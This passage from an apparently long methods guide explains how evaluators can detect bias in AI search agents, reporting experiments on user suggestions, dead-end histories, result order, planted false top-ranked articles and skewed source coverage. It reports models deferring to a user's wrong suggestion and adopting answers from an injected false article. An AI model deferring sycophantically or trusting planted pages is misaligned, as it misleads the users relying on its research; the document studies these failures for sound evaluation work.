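| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
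| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The same suggestion made models miss counter-evidence at different stages. Luna, the faster of the two OpenAI models, surfaced counter-evidence in 76% of runs without the suggestion and in 20.5% with it. It opened counter-evidence in all 41 runs that still surfaced it, so the loss came almost entirely from the searches. Qwen3-Next, an Alibaba model, still surfaced counter-evidence in 66% of runs, but opened it in only 39% of those, down from 77% without the suggestion. An evaluator could not distinguish these two faults using a log that doesn't record surfaced and opened pages separately.

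MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 mostly found and opened the counter-evidence but were still less accurate with the suggestion, so a test of query wording would not have detected a problem in any of them. Among the runs in which MiniMax opened the counter-evidence, 23% ended with the wrong answer without the suggestion and 45% with it. This comparison is only descriptive, because the two groups of runs may differ in other ways.

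Xiao and Yu detected no effect on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. They could rule out a change in accuracy of more than five points in either direction for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, but narrowly failed to do so for Sonnet 5. They drew no conclusion about a tenth model, Fable 5, because many of its answers were missing and the number missing differed between the conditions.

A correct suggestion from the user raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, and Luna gained the most. If the users in a test are usually right, their suggestions will raise the average score even though the agent searches mainly for evidence on the side they named. The evaluator therefore needs cases in which the user is wrong.

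It is hard to tell how large these effects would be on the open web. The documents were typically 17 or 18 words long and each supported at most one side, whereas a real article on meal kits may well discuss both sides. A commercial search engine also returns more than three results and does more than match keywords.

### Why the queries shifted

When a user named the wrong answer, the share of Luna's queries containing that answer rose from 14% to 79%, and the share of its searches that returned more documents for the wrong answer than for the right one rose from 40% to 84%. For Opus 5, these shares rose less, from 16% to 29% and from 39% to 46%.

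Xiao and Yu's search tool ranked documents by matching words, so a query containing "Maren Corvane" returned documents that named her, and most of those supported the wrong answer. An agent that wanted to check the claim fairly might type the same query and get the same one-sided results. For this reason, Xiao and Yu do not claim that Luna was looking for support for the user's answer.

An evaluator can measure how much the name contributes to the skew by removing it from the logged queries and rerunning them. If the results become balanced, the repeated name caused most of the skew. This doesn't explain why the model typed the name, but one possible remedy is to run each query both with and without the user's answer. If the results stay one-sided, other words in the queries must be favouring that side.

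Xiao and Yu also could not separate confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a belief one already holds, from deference to the user. The hypothesis came from the user, so the model might have trusted the user's knowledge, tried to please, or favoured whichever answer was already in front of it. When they asked models to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only the 9.5-point gain, for GLM-5, was statistically detectable. This comparison can't separate the two explanations, because the models' guesses differed from the user's and some may have been right.

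*BASIL* (2025) uses a cleaner design, comparing how far a model's stated beliefs shift when a claim is attributed to no one, to a third party or to the user. A search test could use "one possible answer is Maren Corvane", "a colleague believes it was Maren Corvane" and "I believe it was Maren Corvane", and record which pages the agent finds with each wording. Deference to the user is a more likely cause if counter-evidence disappears mainly with the third wording, but is not needed to explain the loss if it happens equally often with all three.

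I would not expect the effect to vanish without the user.

 

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often shift towards a stated answer even when the prompt attributes it to someone other than the user. When a source described as reliable contradicted the user, models more often agreed with the source. The tests measured answers, not queries, but they suggest that an answer in the prompt can pull a model towards it regardless of who holds it.

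### When earlier searches led nowhere

An agent's own search history can also narrow its next queries. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions that required a chain of four documents to answer, in worlds that also contained a dead-end chain. They filled the agent's history with ten search steps along the dead-end chain, then let it make 12 more tool calls. They counted a change of strategy if at least one of its later searches returned mostly documents from the useful chain. For comparison, they ran the agent with no history and with a neutral history of about the same length, built from unrelated documents.

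Qwen3-Next changed strategy in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. A long history alone therefore lowered the rate by 13 points, and the dead-end content lowered it by another 63.5. The other eight models in this test changed strategy in every run with no history or a neutral one. With the dead-end history, seven still did so in 83–96% of runs, and MiniMax M2.5 did so in all of them.

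Xiao and Yu found little sign that the models stick with a failing plan because they have already put work into it, as people sometimes do. Describing the same steps as another assistant's work made no detectable difference. A simpler possibility is that the names in the history supply the words for the next query, though the experiment doesn't test that directly.

The invented history may also exaggerate how often this happens in practice. In an exploratory version, the agents did all the searching themselves, and the tool steered the first five searches towards the dead end. Qwen3-Next's main problem in this version was that it rarely reached a normal search. It did so in only 25 of 200 runs, but it changed strategy in 24 of those. An evaluator can check for both problems by giving the same question to several fresh copies of the agent, with no history, when a long run seems stuck. If the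 fresh copies soon find documents that the long run missed, the history is probably narrowing the queries.

### Queries that start from the model's memory

Even with a neutral question and no history, the agent has its own guesses. *LiveBrowseComp* found that most of the queries it traced came from such guesses. After a failed search, the agents often just rephrased the previous query. Better queries would not have solved everything, since the models usually failed to promptly use the supporting evidence they retrieved.

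*LiveBrowseComp* also tested models when search could not confirm their guesses. Six models first answered questions without any tools, and on average they got 26.1% right in at least one of four attempts. They then searched a collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. The average fell to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as evidence that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect, and struggle when they can't.

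The instructions may explain part of this large drop. Without tools, the models were instructed to commit to a best guess, while the default search prompt warned against unsupported speculation. A model that found no support and declined to answer would have scored zero, even though declining was sensible. The collection also still contained documents that looked relevant but did not help, and these could have misled even an agent that was not trying to confirm an answer.

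Asking about recent events can limit the role of memory. The benchmark from this work has 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before its construction. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51–77% on the older BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets, 31% and 30%, so the answers to the new questions were probably not much harder to search for.

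Many questions, including the one about meal kits, concern older events, so the evaluator can first ask the model to answer them without tools. If the model answers that meal kits are a lasting business and its queries then return mostly supporting pages, its prior belief is a plausible cause, but the search engine could produce the same result. To help separate these two causes, the evaluator can repeat the test on questions where the model's initial answer is sceptical. If the pages its queries return then lean sceptical, while those returned by the evaluator's own neutral queries do not, the model's beliefs are probably shaping its searches.

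## Test whether result order and source choice change the conclusion

Even with a neutral query, the agent opens only a few of the ranked results. Its choice depends partly on a page's rank and partly on who published it. An evaluator can test the effect of either factor by changing it and keeping the rest of the search the same.

### Reverse the order, keep the documents

In a swap test, two copies of an agent get the same question, the same first query and the same results in opposite orders. Ranking sensitivity is how much an estimate, such as the opened average, changes between the two orders. Xiao and colleagues used this kind of test to find the 0.96 gap after ten rounds of searching.

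Reversing a search engine's results is the easiest method, but it usually puts the least relevant page first, so the agent may do worse simply because it wasted a read. For the meal-kit question, the evaluator could instead swap each supporting page with an opposing page of similar relevance. Both copies of the agent should read from the same saved pages.

Suppose the evaluator runs 20 such pairs. In 11 of them, both copies reach the same verdict. In eight, each copy sides with the pages at the top of its own list, and in one, each copy sides against them. Only the nine pairs that disagree carry information about the direction of an order effect. If order made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, and a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time. (Statisticians call this calculation an exact McNemar test.)

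Comparing the two orders can also reveal a preference that doesn't depend on order. Suppose the opened average is +0.5 with supporting pages first and −0.1 with opposing pages first, a ranking sensitivity of 0.6. The midpoint of the two averages is +0.2, but the pool average is 0, which suggests that the agent favours supporting pages wherever they are listed.

### One right document and one wrong one

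Xiao and Yu ran a swap test in 200 of their small fictional worlds. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first results page always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one unrelated document, and only the order of the right and wrong ones changed. The agent had three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents. As a control, the models also answered without searching, from a prompt containing the full text of all five relevant documents, with either a right or a wrong one first.

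The table shows how many percentage points more often each model adopted the wrong answer when the wrong document came first. The last column gives the share of search runs in which the model declined to choose an answer.

| Model | While searching | All evidence supplied | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
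| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Fable 5 | +9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

Xiao and Yu detected an order effect during search in nine of ten models, ranging from 7.6 to 66 points. The tenth, Fable 5, left so many answers blank that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. When the models had all the evidence at once, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect.

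Searching may not be what makes a model sensitive to order, because the control also removed the step of opening documents and changed the balance of evidence. A model given all five documents saw three that supported the right answer and two that supported the wrong one, whereas an agent that searched once and opened the two relevant results saw one of each. The agent may have sided with the top document partly to break a tie.

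Declining to choose is a sensible response to such a tie. In one logged run, Haiku 4.5 opened both documents and reported that they conflicted, which counted as no choice. Declining also makes small effects hard to interpret. GLM-5 had the smallest effect in the table, but it declined in 89% of its search runs, so it had few chances to be wrong in either order. It also declined in well over half of its control runs, so its zero there doesn't mean it was accurate.

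The effect sizes in the table also depend on the set-up. The documents were only about a sentence long, and the excerpts in the results list often contained the answer, so an agent could adopt a claim without opening a document. In three versions of the test with different page layouts and call limits, the effect for Opus 5 was 7, 36 and 26 points. The direction was the same for every model in every version, which is better evidence than any single number. To get a figure for a particular agent, an evaluator has to run the swap with that agent, on real pages and with its usual search limit.

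### A false article in first place

For a harsher test, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four artificial internets in *The Synthetic Web*, containing thousands of articles in total, and recorded which claims were true. Agents could search and read without limit. In the standard condition, the search tool ranked articles by relevance. In the adversarial condition, it also put one false article at the top of the first results list. This article was written to fit the question and contained invented statistics and study names.

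Each model answered 587 questions ten times without the false article and ten times with it. With the article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1's from 39.0% to 8.4% and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. Two smaller models answered almost no questions correctly in either condition. People who tried a small sample of questions from one world scored 98% without the article and 93% with it, so the questions remained answerable.

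The agents barely searched more when the false article contradicted other pages. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls in the standard condition and 6.61 in the adversarial one. The agents also still stated high confidence in their answers.

Shah and Ozgur suggest that the models rely too heavily on the top result. They may well be right, but the comparison can't establish this, because the adversarial condition both adds a false article and puts it first. A third condition, with the same article in tenth place, would show how much of the damage comes from its position. The prompt also included no advice about checking sources, and GPT-5, the newest model tested, is more than a year old. Still, a drop of 47 points from one added page is far too large to dismiss, however much of it comes from the page's position.

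### Missing the truth or misjudging it

*DRNoise* (2026) includes controls that help distinguish agents that missed the true evidence from those that found it but gave it too little weight. Each of its 100 tasks requires facts from several records. In one, the agent must identify which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to Brindle Components, but no single record names it as the answer. The misleading condition adds one short trade-press review that names another supplier, and the search tool determines where that review ranks.

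Four models solved most of the tasks without the false document, and adding it lowered their accuracy by 66 to 88 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash remained the most accurate, though it fell from 96.3% to 26.0%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 88.7% to 1.0%. Most of the wrong answers were the one planted in the document. Each model gave that answer on between 73% and 98% of the tasks it had solved without the document.

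Further runs with GPT-5.4 varied what it could see:

| What GPT-5.4 had | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Search, no false document | 81 |
| Search, with the false document | 12 |
| Search, with the false document and a report stating the true answer | 63 |
| All the task's records supplied, no false document | 100 |
| All the task's records supplied, with the false document | 91 |

The false document made GPT-5.4 fail 69 more tasks when it had to search, but only nine more when it already had the records. So the model could usually weigh the evidence correctly once it had all of it. Its search logs fit this reading and suggest that it stopped searching before it had enough records to work out the answer. Every run with the false document retrieved at least one true record, but the average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of runs that retrieved a complete chain of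 records fell from 45 to 16.

The control probably makes weighing evidence look easier than it is in practice, because it gives the model the relevant records. An agent on the web has to work out for itself which documents matter. In two of the three runs that *DRNoise* examines closely, the model gave the false answer even after its searches had returned text that refuted it.

A general instruction to verify the evidence raised the score from 12 to 28. Two instructions that were more specific, telling the model to distinguish summaries from underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. But those two instructions describe the trap in advance, so the higher scores show what the model can do with a good hint, not how a normal agent would behave.

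An evaluator can use the same control for the meal-kit question by also giving the agent the whole pool. If the agent answers incorrectly when it searches but correctly when given the whole pool, its search is the main problem. If it is wrong both times, better search results alone are unlikely to fix the error.

*DRNoise* also varied the apparent source of the false claim. Of the tasks GPT-5.4 had previously solved, it gave the planted answer to 84% when the claim appeared in a trade review, 83% when it appeared in an official audit report and 54% when it appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post.

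### Who gets into the results

An agent can judge only the sources that reach it. The most thoroughly audited example is Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its ordinary results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) note in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that, during their study, publishers could use standard web settings to keep their pages out of the summaries, though the same settings also affected ordinary search. Counts of cited sources may therefore miss publishers that did this. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that sites that block Google's AI crawler appear less often in AI Overviews, even though the Overviews can still draw on their pages.

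Publishers differ in how much they gain from keeping their pages open to readers and crawlers. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. A trade newspaper that relies on subscriptions or advertising loses money when a summary replaces a visit, so it may block crawlers or put its articles behind a paywall. A meal-kit company wants people to hear that it is growing, so it makes its press releases free to read. If only the newspaper reported the closures, the open pages will give a more optimistic picture than the web as a whole. Xu and colleagues found paywalls on fewer than 1% of the cited pages they collected, but this doesn't prove that Google avoids paywalled pages, because the share of relevant pages with paywalls is unknown.

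Language and ownership also affect which sources appear. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), 96% of the source domains Qwen cited had Chinese titles, while 76% of those ChatGPT cited had English ones. For a question about meal kits in Europe, an agent that reads mostly English pages may miss a company that launched and failed in Poland. The study also found that several Chinese assistants often cited their parent companies' sites. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu sites, 13.7 times the study's baseline, and ByteDance's Doubao gave 25.9% to ByteDance sites. Grossman and colleagues similarly found that Google's generative systems retrieve more Google-owned content than its ordinary search does.

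The evidence suggests that popularity matters less in Google's AI Overviews than in its ordinary search results, even though each Overview cites only a handful of pages. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews with 61,212 citations. The five most cited sites (YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today) received 20% of those citations, while the five most frequent sites in the ordinary first-page results accounted for 47% of the links. Grossman and colleagues also found that ordinary Google search favours popular, government and educational sites more than the generative systems do.

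*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that the 25 most cited domains supplied about 30% of ChatGPT's citations, 32% of Perplexity's, 28% of Gemini's and only 16% of Copilot's. Some of the cited sites seem to publish machine-written text in bulk. A detector classed all 62 pages from one environmental site as AI-generated, compared with 12% of the 520 pages from Reddit. Detectors make mistakes, but an evaluator who finds many pages flagged as AI-generated should check whether they repeat one original source.

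The evaluator can describe how concentrated the sources in an agent's log are with two measures from *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026). The first is the share of references that go to the most frequent site. The second is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every site appears equally often and approaches 1 when a few sites receive nearly all the references. Neither measures whether the most frequent sites favour one answer.

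### How far AI citations overlap with ordinary search

Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Grossman and colleagues report a much larger difference. They sent 11,500 queries to Google Search and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025 and compared the pages for the 7,439 queries where ordinary search, the AI Overview and Gemini all returned sources. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary search, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary search, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Two lists of nine pages that share three have an overlap of 3/15, or 0.2, so even AI Overviews and ordinary search usually had fewer than three pages in common.

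The two audits probably disagree largely because Xu and colleagues compared domains, while Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages. Two systems can easily cite different articles from the same newspaper, which match by domain but not by page. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) likewise found more overlap when it matched domains than when it matched pages. The audits also used different queries, and about half of those in the Xu audit concerned sport.

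Low overlap between engines' results has to be judged against the overlap expected by chance. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) calculates how much two lists would overlap if each engine had drawn its pages at random from all the pages the engines found. If the engines together found 30 pages and two of them returned ten each, those two would share about 10 × 10 / 30 = 3.3 pages by chance. Results from the same engine also vary from one run to the next, but Grossman and colleagues found that this variation was much smaller than the differences between systems.

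Researchers still disagree about whether AI systems choose better or worse sources than ordinary search. Xu and colleagues found that sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for first-page results. But the scale covered only 60% of the cited links and 49% of the first-page ones, and left out many company-owned sites. Grossman and colleagues found that the generative systems used less credible sources on sensitive topics such as politics. In medicine, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited 44% of the top five ordinary results, and cited commercial health publishers more often and academic and government health services less often. The answer seems to depend on the topic, so an evaluator can't assume that an audit of trending queries applies to a question about business failure.

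Counting citations also doesn't measure how much each source shapes the answer. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes Huang and colleagues' audit of five systems on 11,000 real queries. Wikipedia was the most cited site, and it influenced the generated text even more than its citation count would suggest. In AI Overviews, social media pages influenced the text less than their number would suggest.

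### What changed when models could search Wikipedia or the web

*Safety Devolution in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models performed without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. Retrieval improved the answers to factual questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, a small Llama model's average score on Wikipedia questions rose from 2.15 to 2.95 when it could search Wikipedia. On web questions, its average rose from 3.30 to 3.59 with one web agent and to 3.68 with another.

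Access to Wikipedia or the web made the models' answers more stereotyped and less safe. On one set of questions about stereotypes, where a higher score is better, GPT-4o-mini scored 4.28 without retrieval, 3.54 with Wikipedia, and 3.37 and 3.13 with the two web agents. Its safety score on one set of harmful requests fell from 4.59 without retrieval to 4.10 with Wikipedia and about 4.0 with the web.

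Adding retrieval caused most of the fall, and moving from Wikipedia to the open web made a smaller and less consistent difference. Gemma, a small Google model, gave more stereotyped answers with Wikipedia than with the web. In a further test with Llama, reading one document caused most of the change, and reading many more added little.

This is weak evidence that the open web supplied one-sided material. The agents were also told to search and summarise, which Yu and colleagues think may have distracted the models from judging whether to answer. The scoring may also have affected the results, since one reworded question asked whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, and an agent that found and repeated employment statistics could lose points for stereotyping. Four of the five models had only 3 to 7 billion parameters, so larger current models may behave differently. To learn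 whether the sources changed the conclusion, an evaluator has to keep the agent and its instructions the same and change only what the search can return.

### Change the engine, then remove a source type

To begin the source test, the evaluator runs the same agent on the same question with a second search engine, then compares the lists of pages, the opened averages and the conclusions. The two engines can return pages about different things. For the query "who is john malone at cc", *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* found that two OpenAI set-ups described a professor, while the other engines described a billionaire businessman. Such a difference is a misunderstanding of the question, not a bias for or against an answer.

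Both runs should use a clean browser profile and the same location. Lai and Luczak-Roesch (2019), in *You can't see what you can't see*, asked 30 public officials in New Zealand to rate search results from their own work computers and from two anonymised set-ups. They estimated that personalisation could hide up to 20% of the relevant results. That estimate is old, and it is rather uncertain because the officials gave different ratings to 16–20% of the pages that appeared in two lists.

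Next, the evaluator sorts the opened pages by type and removes, one at a time, each type that supplied a large share, say a fifth or more. Suppose the meal-kit agent opened ten pages. Five came from the companies, and all five supported the claim that meal kits are a lasting business. Three were trade-press articles, of which two supported the claim and one opposed it. The other two were insolvency records, and both opposed it.

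| Pages removed | Pages left | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | +0.4 |
| Company pages | 5 | −0.2 |
| Trade press | 7 | +0.43 |
| Insolvency records | 8 | +0.75 |

Only removing the company pages changes the sign of the average, so the favourable conclusion depends on what the companies say about themselves. Removing any five of the ten pages would have moved the average somewhat, though, and removing five at random would bring it to −0.2 or lower about 8% of the time. Repeating the test over several runs would show whether the pattern holds.

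Deleting pages the agent has already read and asking the model to answer again tests how much the present answer depends on them. Blocking a source type in the search tool and starting again tests whether the agent could have reached the same answer from other sources. The two tests can give different results. An agent that loses access to company pages may find the insolvency register, or it may fill the gap with news articles that copy the companies' press releases. In that case the average would stay high, but the evidence would still come from the companies.

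A conclusion can change under this test without being biased. Removing the insolvency records raises the average to +0.75, but those records are probably the most reliable pages in the set, and the agent was right to use them. The test shows which sources the conclusion depends on, but the evaluator still has to judge whether that dependence is justified.

### Equal numbers can misrepresent the evidence

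Opening the same number of pages from each side corrects one-sided reading only if the evidence is evenly divided. Suppose that 18 of the 20 documents in a pool oppose a claim and two support it, so the pool average is −0.8. An agent that opens two from each side is nine times as likely to open each supporting document as each opposing one, and it gets an average of 0. Its error is 0.8, larger than the 0.6 in the first meal-kit example.

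Journalists call this false balance. It is easy to miss because the report looks fair, with two experts on each side and a careful conclusion that the question remains open. A representative sample from this pool would often look less fair, because four documents drawn at random would include no supporting document about 63% of the time, and a reader might accuse the agent of ignoring the other side.

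Search tools can create the same effect. Xiao and Yu always included three documents for the right answer and varied the number for the wrong answer from one to three. Their first results page always displayed one of each, so that only the order would change. An agent that read just that page would see an even split, even in the worlds where the evidence favored the right answer three to one. Shah and Ozgur recommend that search tools return results from different sites and perspectives, which would make it harder for a single false page to dominate. But if one perspective is rare in the pool, such a tool would also make it look common.

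Quotas by source type have a similar problem. A quota of one company page, one news article and one insolvency record per meal-kit company can't be met for every company, because a company that is still trading has no insolvency record and one that closed may have no website left. It is safer to sample the companies first, in proportion to how many survived and how many closed, and then look for the best evidence on each.

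## Retrieve failure cases and counter-evidence deliberately

To sample surviving and closed companies in proportion to their numbers, an evaluator first has to find the closed ones. A failure case is an example of the kind of thing being judged that went badly, such as a comparable company that closed. Search agents can overlook failure cases even when the question asks for them.

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 94 tasks from seven companies. One task was to write a report on AI-agent start-ups in 2025, including which ones had failed or been acquired and why. No model reported the distressed sale of Robin AI, a start-up that had reached a Series C funding round. The models searched for phrases such as "AI agent startups 2025", which returned mostly announcements of successful funding rounds. None searched for "AI startup failures" or "AI startup bankruptcy".

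More searching of the same kind would probably not have helped. Claude Opus 4.6 typically made 30 to 50 search attempts on these research tasks and MiniMax M2.5 made three to five, but both missed the sale. The models also missed some less prominent successes, such as Gamma, which had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue with 50 employees, so their bias may be towards companies with a lot of coverage rather than towards good news. Failed companies would still be missed more often if they get less coverage.

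Lu and colleagues diagnose this fault but don't test a remedy. They didn't rerun the task with queries about failures, so it is unclear whether such queries would have found Robin AI. They name one missed failure but don't count how many known failures each model found. They also found that GPT-5.2 scored 0.4 on one research task in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 0 in Anthropic's Claude Code, apparently because Codex's instructions encouraged more tool use. If instructions can change how persistently a model searches, they may also change what it searches for.

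### Decide what counts as a failure

The evaluator should define failure before searching, because many cases are ambiguous. An acquisition sounds like a success, but in a distressed sale the investors may have lost most of their money. The *AlphaEval* task grouped failed and acquired start-ups under one heading, so a model could fill that part of its report with profitable acquisitions.

Tang and Carson (2026) tested DealsFlow, a system that helps a UK early-stage fund manager assess pitch decks, on 243 of the fund's past investments. They classed an investment as a write-off if its total value was zero, and 47 of the 243 (19%) met that definition. Counting the ten investments that the fund sold at a loss raises the share to 23%, and counting another 14 that it still holds at a reduced value raises it to 29%. An agent that searched only for bankruptcies would miss many cases where investors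 lost money.

The definition also needs a time limit. None of the 73 investments made in the last two years was a write-off, compared with 43 of the 142 that were at least three years old (30%). The recent companies had not had time to fail. Across all the investments, the year alone was enough to identify the write-off in 72% of pairs of one write-off and one other investment. Among the older investments, the year did not clearly help. A list full of recent launches will likewise make almost any industry look safe.

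The meal-kit question sets a limit of five years after launch, and all the companies launched by 2018, so each has had the full five years. The evaluator still has to classify the ambiguous cases. A company that a supermarket bought and kept running counts as a survivor. One that switched to ready meals counts as a failure, even if it now makes a profit, because the question is about meal kits.

### Search where failures leave records

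The simplest change is to add queries that contain the words people use when something goes wrong. The right words and the best records depend on the question:

| Question about | Failure cases | Words to try | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Closures, distressed sales, abandoned products | "liquidation", "ceased trading", "refund" | Company and insolvency registers, old directories |
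| Medical treatments | Null results, harms, trials that stopped early | "no significant difference", "terminated", "adverse events" | Trial registers, regulators' safety notices |
| Consumer products | Recalls, withdrawals, complaints | "recall", "discontinued", "stopped working" | Recall databases, archived product pages |
| Software | Abandoned projects, failed deployments | "deprecated", "migrated from", "post-mortem" | Issue trackers, archived code |

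Searching with these words introduces its own selection bias. A search for "meal-kit bankruptcy" will probably return the companies that lost the most money and miss the ones that closed quietly after a year. Searching for each company by name avoids part of this problem. The evaluator takes company names from the old industry directory used to check the pool, looks each one up in the company register, and searches the web for the name together with words such as "closed" or "administrators". If a company's website is gone, an archived copy of its last version may contain the closing announcement.

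A reasonable query template can easily omit searches for bad news, as the one in DealsFlow does. The system sends up to ten web queries per application, covering the founders, the market, news and funding, competitors, and customers and traction. None of them is about closures, lawsuits or complaints, although DealsFlow also retrieves each company's legal status and secured debts from Companies House, the UK company register. In a separate check of 20 reports, two reviewers found that the sources fully supported 84% of the 240 cited claims, but they listed nine material issues that the reports had left out. Tang and Carson do not say whether different queries would have found those issues.

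Registers have limits too. They record legal entities, so a dissolved company may have moved its business to a new one, and a company listed as active may have stopped trading. They may also supply information newer than the material an agent is assessing. DealsFlow received each company's current status, so when it assessed an old pitch deck, it had access to the fact that the company had since dissolved. That information is useful for counting failures, but it would spoil a test of whether an agent can predict them.

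### Compare failures with similar successes

A list of failures does not explain why companies fail, because successful companies may have the same features. For each failed meal-kit company, the evaluator can look for a surviving one that launched in the same year and country with similar funding. The evaluator should not match on the feature under study. If the question is whether subscription discounts cause companies to fail, pairing companies with the same discounts would remove the difference the evaluator needs to examine.

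The evaluator should also run the same queries for both members of each pair, though these may still return more evidence for one than for the other. DealsFlow used the same query templates for every company and recorded whether an outside source or the company register supported each of four kinds of factual claim in a pitch deck. Among the 142 older investments, it found such support for 63.6% of the claim categories when the investment was later worth more than double its cost, but for only 37.8% when it was a write-off.

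Tang and Carson give two possible explanations. Successful companies attract more coverage later, and the searches had no date limit, so the system could have found pages published after the investment. Alternatively, companies with real customers from the start may get more coverage early and also be more likely to succeed. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a rule that drops companies with too few independent sources would probably remove more failures than successes. One reliable record that a company closed should be enough to include it.

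A sample can also contain many failures and still leave out a whole class of companies. All 243 companies in the DealsFlow test had received money from the fund, which has no recorded outcomes for the applicants it rejected. The test therefore can't show how often the system would turn down a good company. An agent that takes its failure cases from investors' portfolios has the same problem, since it learns only about failures among funded companies. Test questions about surviving firms would also leave out failures.

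### Record searches that find nothing

A search for failures that returns nothing stays in the log, like any other query. An empty result is stronger evidence against a failure when the search was more likely to find one if it existed. Suppose the evaluator thinks a company is equally likely to have closed or survived. If a web search finds evidence of closure for 25% of closed companies and never reports a false closure, an empty result lowers the chance of closure only from 50% to 43%. If a register lists 95% of closures, an empty result lowers the chance to about 5%.

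The statement "no evidence of closure was found" does not distinguish between these two results. It would be more useful to name the source and say how complete it is. An agent should also put companies without evidence of closure in a third group, untraced, rather than count them as survivors, until another record shows that they were trading after five years.

### Tell the agent to look for counter-evidence

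The easiest way to get more counter-evidence, meaning evidence against the answer the agent currently favours, is to ask for it in the agent's instructions. Xiao and Yu tried two such instructions in the small fictional worlds described earlier, where a user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. One told the agent to search for counter-evidence before answering, and the other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen.

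The table shows changes in percentage points compared with runs that had the same wrong suggestion but no added instruction. "Opened" is the share of runs in which the agent opened a document supporting the right answer.

| Model | Search against: opened | Search against: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
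| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

The instruction to search for opposing evidence worked well for Sol, Luna and Qwen3-Next, which had been missing the right documents. Sol recovered nearly all of the 42 points it had lost to the user's suggestion, and Luna recovered 30 of its 43.5. The instruction to read both sides helped them less, perhaps because an agent that has seen only one candidate answer can follow it without searching again.

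The other results don't fit the idea that an agent only needs to read the opposing evidence. GLM-5 was already opening the right documents in most runs, and the instruction barely changed that. Yet GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, more than the 21.2 points it had lost to the suggestion, so the instruction must have done more than cancel the suggestion. GLM-5 had not chosen an answer in 22% of its runs, and choosing one more often may explain part of the gain.

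MiniMax M2.5 opened the right documents more often but became less accurate. In these worlds, first-hand records from the time supported the right answer, and later records supported the wrong one. An agent that reads both has to work out which to trust, and MiniMax may be bad at this. The model may also have sometimes favoured the right answer already, in which case the instruction would have sent it to look for evidence for the wrong one. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

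The second possibility matters because the user had suggested a wrong answer in all these runs, so looking for opposing evidence usually meant looking for the truth. When a user is right, the same instruction could lead an agent to dwell on a few poor documents and abandon a correct answer. Xiao and Yu describe these tests, which covered only six models, as exploratory. An evaluator considering such an instruction should test it on equal numbers of questions where the first answer is right and where it is wrong, and measure accuracy as well as the pages opened.

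### Give the search to a separate agent

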